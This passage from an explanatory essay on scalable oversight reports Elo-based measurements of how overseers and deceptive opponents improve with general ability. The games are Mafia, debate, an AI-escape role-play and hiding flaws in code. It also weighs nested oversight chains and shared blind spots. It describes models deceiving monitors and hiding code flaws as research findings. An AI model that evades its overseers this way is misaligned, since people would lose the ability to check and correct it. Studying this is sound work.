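1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Each language model has a general rating, plus separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent in each game. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The important question is how quickly the overseer and opponent ratings rise with general ability.

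Results varied across four games. In Mafia, where villagers try to identify a secret killer, general ability improved detection more than deception. In debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In a role-playing game about an AI trying to escape from a company, overseers also gained more from general ability than their opponents did.

In the fourth game, opponents had to hide a flaw in a computer program, and their success rose much faster with general ability than the overseers' did. This was because the more capable models were more likely to write a flawed program that otherwise worked, not because they were better at hiding flaws.

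These slopes matter to a designer who improves detector and optimizer together. If detection skill rises faster with general ability than evasion skill does, equally capable pairs become safer over time. If evasion skill rises faster, matching the optimizer's general ability won't be enough.

The ratings have a serious limitation: they assume that one number can describe a player's skill at a game, which the Go adversaries contradict. An adversary that beats KataGo 97% of the time should be rated about 600 points above it, yet amateurs beat the adversary. Engels and colleagues prompted their opponents to deceive the overseer but did not train them against it, so their results may be weak evidence about an opponent that can practise. The models they tested are also much weaker than those of late 2026.

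### Who checks the detector

If a detector has to be about as capable as the optimizer, people may find it just as hard to check. The detector's concepts might have broken down, or it might have goals of its own. If people use another capable system to check the detector, they have the same problem checking that system.

One proposed solution is a chain in which people trust a weak system to check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next if it passes, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of success. The table applies their formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that skill at overseeing and skill at evading both rise one point for each point of general ability. The overseer's head start is its advantage over an equally capable opponent.

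| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

More steps make each gap smaller but add chances to fail. A chain therefore helps only when the task already favours the overseer, and only a little in these examples. Engels and colleagues found larger benefits for some other combinations of gap and head start.

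With the measured ratings and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of successful oversight across a 400-point gap was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws and 9.4% for the escape game. In debate, a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four estimates fall as the gap grows.

The multiplication treats the steps as independent, but systems built in similar ways may share blind spots. Wang and colleagues' ring adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. It even won a few games against the program Tseng and colleagues built on a different kind of network.
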